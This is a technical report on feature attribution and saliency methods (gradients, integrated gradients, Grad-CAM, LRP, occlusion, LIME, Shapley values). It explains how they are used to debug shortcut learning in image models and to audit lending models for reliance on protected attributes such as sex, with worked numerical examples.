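# Using feature attribution and saliency maps to find the causes of model errors and to test for reliance on protected attributes

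## What attribution methods measure and the two questions put to them

Feature attribution methods give each part of a model's input a number for how much that part contributed to one output. For images, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Engineers use attribution mainly to find out why a model makes mistakes and to check whether its decisions depend on a person's sex, race, age or another legally protected characteristic.

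The methods began with images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's score, while *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered parts of a picture and recorded how the output changed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Both work on almost any kind of model, including those that lenders run on tables of applicant data.

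### The basic terms

In this report, a model is a function that takes a list of input values and returns a number. The number might be the estimated probability that a loan applicant will repay, or that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A feature is one part of the input, such as the income on a loan application, a pixel or region of an X-ray, or a word in a document.

An attribution method assigns each feature a score for a given output. Suppose a loan model's average output is 0.60, but its output for Ms Novak is 0.35. A SHAP-type method divides the shortfall of 0.25 among her features, for example −0.30 for a missed payment, −0.05 for part-time work and +0.10 for her income. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues instead rank pixels by how sharply the output responds to a small change in each one, and these sensitivities need not add up to any particular total.

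The 0.60 in the example comes from a baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) that stands for a feature being absent. A loan application can't lack an income, so the method has to put something in its place. Common choices are zero, the average of the data, a sample of training records or, for images, a blurred copy of the picture. The choice can change whether a feature counts for or against someone. Ms Novak earns 40,000 a year and applicants on average earn 30,000, so her income counts in her favour. If the lender compared her only with approved applicants, who earn 50,000 on average, the same income would count against her under the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, traces many disagreements between methods to such choices and concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

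A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's overall pneumonia rate. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists other cues that chest X-ray models exploit, including tubes, pacemakers and the marker for the patient's left side. A saliency map can expose a cue like the token if it highlights the token in the corner of the scan instead of the lungs.

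A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers grounds including age, race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status (National Consumer Law Center). A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames, occupations and length of credit history as examples from lending. The length of an applicant's credit history helps an underwriter predict repayment but may also reveal the applicant's age. Being a proxy is a matter of degree and doesn't by itself make a feature illegitimate. Credit scores, as Sharma notes, also differ between demographic groups, and lenders have generally agreed to accept them.

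### Two tasks

The first use of attribution is debugging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts defects by where they enter: the training data (wrong labels, or a background that happens to match the label), the model itself (a coding error that resets its weights), or the input at the time of use (an image unlike anything in training). An engineer who sees wrong outputs, or suspects the model will fail elsewhere, hopes the attribution scores will point to the cause. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A list of influential features with "patient ID" at the top would reveal this problem, which is hard to spot from predictions and raw records.

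They also tested the idea on people, using a classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing any attribution, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the snow themselves, and it is an extremely visible cue.

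The second use is auditing for reliance on a protected attribute. The auditor knows from the start which attribute matters, and there may be no error to explain, because a model can predict repayment accurately and still rely on sex. The two tasks overlap when a model uses a protected attribute as a shortcut. For example, chest X-ray models can estimate a patient's age from the image, and an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model could raise its estimate of heart disease because the patient looks old.

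In both tasks the investigator is looking for a cause, but attribution scores are not defined as causal effects. A causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Most attribution methods, as Sarpong and Commey point out, compute an association relative to a chosen reference. That association is causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state. This matters especially in the audit, because the claim being audited is ambiguous.

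### Four things that "the model depends on sex" can mean

People who say a model uses sex may mean direct reliance, where the output changes when someone edits the sex field and holds everything else fixed. This edit is an intervention test, and the share of decisions that change is the flip rate. They may instead mean indirect reliance, where the output depends on sex only through proxies. They may also mean that the model encodes sex, so that it may be possible to predict a person's sex from the layers of intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Finally, they may mean that the model approves a larger share of men than of women. The difference is the selection-rate gap, and the fairness standard called demographic parity requires it to be zero.

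A hypothetical lender shows how these differ. A hundred women and a hundred men apply for loans, and the lender's file has three columns: sex, working hours, and whether the applicant has missed a payment.

| Applicants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, no missed payment | 40 | 40 |
| Full-time, missed payment | 10 | 30 |
| Part-time, no missed payment | 20 | 20 |
| Part-time, missed payment | 30 | 10 |

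Working hours are a proxy for sex in this population, since 50 of the women and 70 of the men work full-time. A missed payment on its own does not help predict sex, because 40 women and 40 men have one. A small neural network with a single inner layer might end up applying any of the following five rules.

| Rule | Who gets a loan | Women / men approved | Direct reliance on sex | Uses working hours (a proxy) | Inner layer encodes sex |
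|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Full-time workers | 50 / 70 | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Hours and payments | Full-time workers with no missed payment | 40 / 40 | No | Yes | No |
| Payments | Everyone with no missed payment | 60 / 60 | No | No | Yes |
| Compensating | Full-time workers, plus part-time women with no missed payment | 70 / 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient to men | All men, plus women with no missed payment | 60 / 100 | Yes | No | Yes |

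Under the hours rule, editing the sex field changes nobody's result, yet the gap is 20 percentage points. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a paper on a fairness-debugging tool, reports a similar result on Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records. The race column had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where equal rates would give 1. Other columns are probably acting as proxies for race, though the two figures don't identify which ones. The tool trains its own network on the data, so the result may not hold for a lender's actual model.

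The hours-and-payments rule relies on a proxy without producing a gap between women and men, because full-time men in this population miss more payments than full-time women, and this offsets the difference in working hours. The rule's inner layer stores only a yes or no (full-time with a clean record), and equal numbers of women and men get a yes, so knowing the stored value doesn't help anyone guess an applicant's sex. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports a real case of proxies without a gap. Its models met every formal fairness condition in the study, while marital status carried more weight than any single financial variable, with a normalised SHAP value of up to 0.195. This is good evidence that the models used marital status, but whether they thereby used gender depends on how well marital status predicts gender in that data, which has to be measured separately.

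Under the payments rule, the inner layer keeps a copy of the sex column, and the last step of the calculation multiplies it by zero. Sex can therefore be read exactly from the inner layer, but it plays no part in any decision. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the general point, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, that a model can contain information without using it. A common test freezes a disease-detection network, attaches a new final layer and trains that layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the information is present, but the original final layer may weight the same intermediate numbers differently and not use it.

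Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared what models encode about patients with what disease classifiers use. They measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the models' internal numbers at 0.942, but when the researchers subtracted the trace of sex and retrained the disease classifiers, performance across ten chest findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered performance by 0.018. Performance also differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, while removing race lowered it by only 0.0015, so the models' use of race, at least as measured here, doesn't account for the difference between groups. However, the subtraction was linear, and a more flexible network could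 still recover sex from what remained at 0.97. The classifiers therefore made almost no linear use of sex, but the experiment doesn't rule out nonlinear use.

An auditor who only counts approvals is most likely to miss the compensating rule. It approves 70 women and 70 men, but if the sex field were changed, 20 part-time women would lose their loans and 20 part-time men would gain them, a flip rate of 20%. The rule that is lenient to men ignores working hours and still has the largest gap of the five, which shows that direct reliance on sex can produce a gap without proxies.

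The four claims are related, since a selection-rate gap can't arise (beyond chance) unless the model uses the sex field or other features that, singly or together, carry information about sex. But none of the four can stand in for the rest, and an attribution score on the sex column bears only on direct reliance. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that adds two columns, x and y, and ignores every other column, including one that contains 2x. SHAP correctly gives the 2x column a score of zero. But 2x determines x, and when the paper also counts influence through proxies, 2x has as much influence as x. If 2x were the protected attribute, it would be true both that it had no direct influence and that, with proxies counted, it had as much influence as any column. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues,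 2016) likewise distinguishes direct from indirect influence, and aims to detect the influence of attributes to which a model never refers.

The remaining claims need other evidence. An investigator tests for encoding by training a second classifier on the inner layer. Finding a selection-rate gap requires no attribution, only a count of decisions by group.

### Scores for one decision and summaries over many

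Ms Novak's scores are local, meaning they apply only to her application. A lender that wants to know how its model behaves in general needs a global summary over many decisions. The two can differ because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, a feature that matters little overall may decide a particular case. The reverse also happens.

The usual way to get a global score from local ones is to average them, and the choice of average can change the conclusion. In the compensating rule example, suppose a method scores the sex column by taking each decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and subtracting the average of the results when the field reads "woman" and when it reads "man". The 20 part-time women whose loans depend on the field each score +0.5, the 20 part-time men who would get a loan if the field were edited each score −0.5, and the other 160 applicants score 0. The average over all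 applicants is zero, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the model ignores sex. The average of the absolute values is 0.1, which shows that sex matters but not whom it helps. Separate averages for each sex, with the signs kept, are +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, which shows both that the model uses sex and that this favours women.

*Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) bases its audit procedure on group averages of this kind and warns that the method of averaging can amplify or smooth out disparities between groups. In the example above, averaging absolute values would give 0.1 for both women and men, which would look like equal treatment.

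Images are harder to summarise. The income column means the same thing in every application, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a rib in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. An average of saliency maps therefore means little until someone has labelled the regions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) discusses ways to total the scores by labelled segment, and cautions that a segment's total of 15, for example, is not meaningful on its own because it depends on the saliency method, the dataset and the model. Without labels, someone has to look through the maps one at a time. Cooke and colleagues list this as a drawback of saliency maps in radiology, where the reviewers have to be experts.

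## Computing gradient-based scores

Someone with access to the neural network itself, not just its outputs, can score features by computing gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes as that feature changes, with the other features held fixed. If raising Ms Novak's income by 100 would raise her estimated probability of repayment from 0.3500 to 0.3502, the gradient for income is about 0.002 per 1,000.

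Gradients can be computed with backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train neural networks. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input, which gives the gradients for all input values together. This is far quicker than estimating the gradients by changing each input value slightly and rerunning the model, which would take 150,528 reruns for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The pass counts below treat one forward and one backward pass as a single pass.

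Gradient-based methods need the network's weights and an output that changes gradually with the input. They don't work on models made of decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps, making the gradient zero almost everywhere.

### Plain gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues scores each feature by the size of its gradient:

scoreᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

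For a colour image, software usually combines the red, green and blue values into one number per pixel. Computing the map takes one pass and needs no baseline. However, the scores depend on units. The gradient for an amount in thousands of dollars is a thousand times the gradient for the same amount in dollars, so comparing scores across columns of a table makes sense only after putting the columns on a common scale.

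A more serious problem arises where the output has levelled off. Suppose a lender's model raises an applicant's score for savings up to 10,000 but no further, so that f(x) = min(x, 1), with savings x in tens of thousands. An applicant with 20,000 (x = 2) scores 1, and would score 0 with no savings. Savings account for the whole difference, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because a small change in savings would not change the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to argue that gradients alone are not an adequate attribution method. The problem can also arise where the output is still rising slightly. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

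Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

It also takes one pass, and it removes the dependence on units. In a linear model, each score is the feature's weight times its value, which is what the feature adds to the output. It doesn't help with the savings example, since 2 × 0 is still 0, and it has a different problem when features interact. For example, if f = x₁·x₂, the output at (2, 3) is 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which sum to twice the output. Each feature gets credit for the whole product because setting either one to zero would remove all of it.

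SmoothGrad addresses a more visible defect, the speckle in plain gradient maps of images. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + noiseₙ

This takes one pass for each of the N noisy copies. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) used an N of 50 in its experiments. Engineers can also apply the same averaging to other gradient methods, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes.

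The score depends heavily on the noise level. In the savings example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the score is 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is only 0.02. More noise gives a smoother map, but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood and is less specific to the particular input. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

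### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The engineer chooses a baseline x′, draws a straight line from it to the input x, computes the gradient at points along the line, averages, and multiplies by how far the feature has moved:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the savings example with baseline 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

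For the product at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores sum to 6, which equals the change in the product from the baseline.

Integrated gradients scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. This property is called completeness. Let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the scores. Without completeness, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 would only show which of the two features ranks higher.

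Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each requiring one pass. With a single step, taken at the input, and a zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input, so the scores in the product example are 6 and 6 again. With 20 steps they are 3.15 each, a total 5% too high, and with 100 steps they are 3.03 each. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output, which is easy to do, and adding steps if the two disagree.

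The check doesn't show whether the split between features is right, because any smooth route from baseline to input gives the same total. If the route first raises x₁ to 2 and then raises x₂ to 3, the scores for the product are 0 and 6. The route doesn't affect the scores when each feature contributes to the output separately, but most neural networks combine features. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

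### Grad-CAM and altered backpropagation

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a common type of image model. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called channels, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, sets out three steps, normally applied to the last such layer:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel.
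2. Average the gradients within each channel k to get its weight wₖ.
3. Add up the channels Aₖ using these weights, and replace negative totals with zero: map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ).

Software then stretches the result over the original picture. The method takes one pass and requires the layer's values as well as its gradients. The scores are not complete, and the map can't show evidence against the class because the last step discards negative totals.

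The map is also coarse. If the layer's grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small metal token on an X-ray could share a cell with part of the patient's shoulder. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) attributes maps' failure to show small or faint features to the averaging in step 2. Averaging can even remove a channel from the map entirely. If a channel is equally active in two cells, with a gradient of +4 in one, −4 in the other and 0 elsewhere, its weight is zero, although the class score depends on both cells. HiResCAM, a variant, avoids this by multiplying values and gradients cell by cell before adding them up.

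Guided backpropagation is an older method that changes the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at units that output zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient, which produces crisp outlines, but the maps look much the same even after random numbers replace the network's weights.

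Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes "relevance" back through the network instead of gradients. It treats the output as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, repeating this down to the input. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the units that made them get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to the output. The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel (in the same example, contributions of 2 and −1.9 would get 120 and −114), so practical versions add a small constant to the divisor or use different rules for different layers. LRP takes about as much computation as one pass but needs access to every layer. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function and showed that LRP scores them differently, so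 a score may partly reflect how the network is built.

### Choosing and reporting the baseline

Integrated gradients avoids that problem, but its scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the product at (2, 3) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the points on the line become (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ still averages 1.5, but x₁ has moved by only 1, so its score is 1.5. The gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ has moved by 3, so its score is 4.5. The output is 0 at both baselines and both sets of scores sum to 6, so both pass the completeness check. Each set describes the change in output from its own baseline.

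A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, and this could badly mislead an audit. If a lender codes women as 0 and men as 1 and uses an all-zero baseline, every woman's score for sex is zero, however heavily the model relies on it. An average baseline avoids this but may represent a state that never occurs, a problem *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises for climate and weather models. In the lending example, no applicant has a sex of 0.5, so the network's output at that value is unreliable.

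With images, a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, which matters because a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area on an X-ray. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image because it contains no objects and typically gets a score near zero, while Sarpong and Commey consider it almost always the wrong choice. The evidence favours Sarpong and Commey. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test, on 500 photographs, of how well the scores identify pixels whose removal or restoration changes the prediction. The result for integrated gradients was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

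Several recent methods use an image generator to supply both a new baseline and a curved, supposedly more realistic path from it to the image. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested the two changes separately on three image datasets and two classifiers. The curved paths brought no consistent benefit. With one generator, straightening the path while keeping the same endpoints improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. With the other, results improved in 10 comparisons and worsened in 13.

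The baseline mattered much more. One test deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how much of the correct class's probability remained on average, where lower is better. The result was 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.127 with a single image of random noise, and 0.090 with an average over 16 noise images, which took 16 times as much computation as either single-image baseline. The 16-image version ranked first of 15 methods on seven of nine measures. The deletion test has a baseline of its own, because it replaces deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour, but the noise images also did well on measures that delete nothing.

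Another approach, from *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), replaces the line of single inputs with a path of distributions. It starts from a broad spread of random images and gradually narrows that spread around the input image. At each stage it averages the model's output over samples and attributes the changes in this average to the pixels. A single odd region on the way from baseline to input then has less influence on the scores.

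On 1,000 photographs, they checked whether the summed scores of random groups of pixels matched the change in output when those pixels were removed. The correlation was 0.080 for their method and 0.020 for ordinary integrated gradients. This is a clear improvement, but 0.080 is still too low to use the summed scores to predict the effect of removing the pixels. The two methods differ in both starting point and path, and the comparison doesn't include averaging over noise baselines, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the path. Their method took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165, and its scores are complete only for the averaged output, not for the model's actual output.

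*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead defines the baseline by the model's prediction. The method alters the input step by step toward a point where the model gives every class the same probability. This is a reasonable meaning of "no information" for a classifier, but a lender asking why Ms Novak did worse than approved applicants would still need those applicants as the baseline.

The engineer should decide on the comparison first and choose the baseline to match it. If no single baseline is clearly right, averaging over many (real applicants for a loan model, noise images for a picture) is safer than picking one, and a conclusion that reverses under another reasonable baseline deserves little weight. The report should state the baseline, the output explained (a probability or a raw class score), the number of steps, and the gap between the summed scores and the change in output.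 "Zero baseline" isn't specific enough for images, because zero is mid-grey rather than black if the software rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist also covers whether anyone took absolute values of the scores, smoothed them or clipped them before drawing the map.

### Which method to use with full access

| Method | Passes | Access needed | min(x, 1) at 2 | x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) |
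|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | Gradients at the input | 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | Gradients at the input | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 1) | 1 per noisy copy | Gradients at the input | 0.16 | 3 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1 per step | Gradients at the input | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | Values and gradients of a convolutional layer | Not applicable | Not applicable |
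| LRP | About 1 | Every layer | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |

Integrated gradients is the best of these methods for most questions about how much a feature contributed. Its scores add up to a known total, they don't depend on how the network implements its function, and the engineer can check the arithmetic. Computing time is rarely an obstacle for a few hundred decisions, since 50 steps on a standard image classifier take about a sixth of a second in Murphy and Shrestha's timings.

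The plain gradient shows only which small changes to a given input would move the output. It is the right tool for that purpose and needs no baseline. SmoothGrad justifies its extra passes when a person has to read the map and speckle makes it hard to read. Gradient times input is exact for linear models. For other networks, its main advantage is speed, which might matter when scoring millions of records.

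Grad-CAM suits a first look through a large set of images. An engineer who suspects a cue smaller than a grid cell should follow up with a pixel-level method. LRP gives scores with a fixed total in about one pass, which can matter for a very large network, but anyone who uses it has to report the rule for each layer. There is little reason to choose guided backpropagation for debugging or auditing.

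## Computing perturbation-based scores: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Most need no weights or gradients, so an auditor can use them on decision trees, or on a vendor's model that customers can access only through an online service. This section gives the compute each method needs in model runs, where one run is one forward pass on one input.

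### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a baseline value and records the drop in the output:

scoreₚ = f(x) − f(x with part p replaced)

In an image, the hidden part is usually a square patch that slides across the picture. The original test, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the text on the bodywork was the strongest feature in one of the network's late layers, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

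Occluding a 224 by 224 pixel image with a 35 by 35 pixel square, moved seven pixels at a time, takes 28 × 28 = 784 model runs. Tabular data requires only one extra run per column. Occluding a single column is an intervention test that replaces the column's value with the baseline.

Each score measures how much the model's output falls when one part of the input is removed and the rest is kept. The scores don't have to add up to any particular total. In the product example, occlusion with a zero baseline counts the 6 twice, as gradient times input does.

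### LIME

LIME removes many parts at once, in random combinations:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels ("super-pixels").
2. Make thousands of variants with random parts removed, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and read off its coefficients as the scores.

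In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is a variant of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x are kept in z. D is the distance between x and z, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of parts with non-zero coefficients, for instance at ten.

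For tabular data, LIME software usually draws new values for the columns instead of deleting them. Each coefficient then measures how the output changes as that column's value rises.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

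They also trained models that used at most ten features for any decision, so that they knew which features LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of them, which is a good result, but this measure doesn't count features that LIME lists wrongly. A procedure that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction.

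### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, it starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, crediting each with the change in output at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

scoreᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

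The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. Here n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others come from the baseline. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all of the following properties:

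- The scores are complete, like those of integrated gradients.
- A feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- If someone alters the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

They also asked people to divide money in a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, based on the best individual score. The Shapley split is $3, $2 and $0. In this task and a similar one, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods, so the rule matches a common idea of fair credit. But the next example suggests that fair credit often isn't what an engineer needs to repair a model.

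### When two cues each suffice

When f = max(a, b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1 if either cue is present. Covering a leaves b, so the output stays at 1 and a scores 0. Cue b scores 0 for the same reason. Occlusion therefore gives neither cue any credit, even though covering both would reduce the output to 0.

Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which a and b can be added. In either order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. Occlusion misses the cues because, as Sarpong and Commey put it in Shapley terms, it uses only the combination in which every other feature is already present.

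LIME's scores depend on the kernel width. Suppose LIME uses all four combinations of a and b and measures squared distance by the number of cues removed. Each cue then scores 0.5 with a very wide kernel, 0.27 with σ = 1, and 0.02 with σ = 0.5. A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to variants missing at most one cue, so it reproduces occlusion's mistake.

Plain gradients also miss redundant cues, because the output has levelled off, as in the savings example. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 0.5 to each input.

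Suppose a chest X-ray classifier can recognise the hospital from either a metal token or the style of the lettering on the scan. An engineer who covers only the token sees no change in the output and may conclude that the classifier doesn't use it, then make the same mistake with the lettering. Covering both at once would expose the problem. Testing every pair is practical for a short list of suspected features (ten features make 45 pairs), but not for all the patches in an image.

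Shapley values identify both cues, but they don't predict what a repair will do. The models max(a, b) and (a + b)/2 both give each cue a value of 0.5, yet removing one cue halves the output of (a + b)/2 and leaves the output of max(a, b) unchanged. The engineer therefore needs Shapley values to find the candidate cues, then occlusion of each cue alone and of both together to learn how they combine. Retraining can make matters worse. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others.

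In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) devised a test of attribution methods for this weakness on a real image network. They start from an image of random noise and optimise two patches until either one alone produces the same output as both. A method that handles redundancy should give the two patches similar scores.

### What a Shapley value can hide

A feature can also affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. If f is 1 when exactly one of features a and b is present and 0 otherwise, then at a = b = 1 the output is 0. Each feature adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so both average to zero, yet removing either one would change the output to 1. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes this cancellation in general terms. A zero score on the sex column therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores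 sex, so an audit still needs an intervention test.

They also show the reverse, a non-zero score for a feature that does not affect the decision. A lender might score homeowners on savings and renters on length of employment. Changing a homeowner's employment record would not change her result. But the Shapley calculation includes combinations in which her housing status comes from the baseline applicants, some of whom rent. If half of them rent, and her employment record would score 8 points above average on the renters' scale, employment gets a score of +2 points.

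Amoukou and Brunel think a local score should not behave this way. A lender who told her that her employment history had helped would be misleading her, even though one could argue that the score correctly describes how her prediction differs from the average applicant's, housing status included.

### How SHAP approximates Shapley values

With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) sets to evaluate. If the baseline consists of 100 applicants, each set needs 100 model runs, for a total of about 105 million runs for one decision. SHAP software therefore approximates the Shapley values or exploits the structure of the model.

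KernelSHAP works on any model. Like LIME, it runs the model on random combinations of present and absent features and fits a weighted sum, but it uses different weights:

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of features present and C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With 20 features, a set of one feature or of 19 has a weight of 0.05, while a set of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. The most informative sets are those where a feature acts almost alone or joins almost all the others. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full set, so the software forces the fit to match the output exactly at both, which makes the scores sum to the right total.

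Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit uses these weights, has no complexity penalty and includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't have this property. In the max example, the two scores must sum to 1, and each should be as close as possible to 1, the output for that cue alone, so the best fit gives each cue 0.5.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples only some of the sets, so its scores carry random error. *Shapley Values* (2025) found that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. In its example, a standard statistical formula estimated the error accurately with 256 samples. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same set twice, so that the sampling error reaches zero once the software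 has used every set. With ten features there are only 1,024 sets, so there is little reason to sample.

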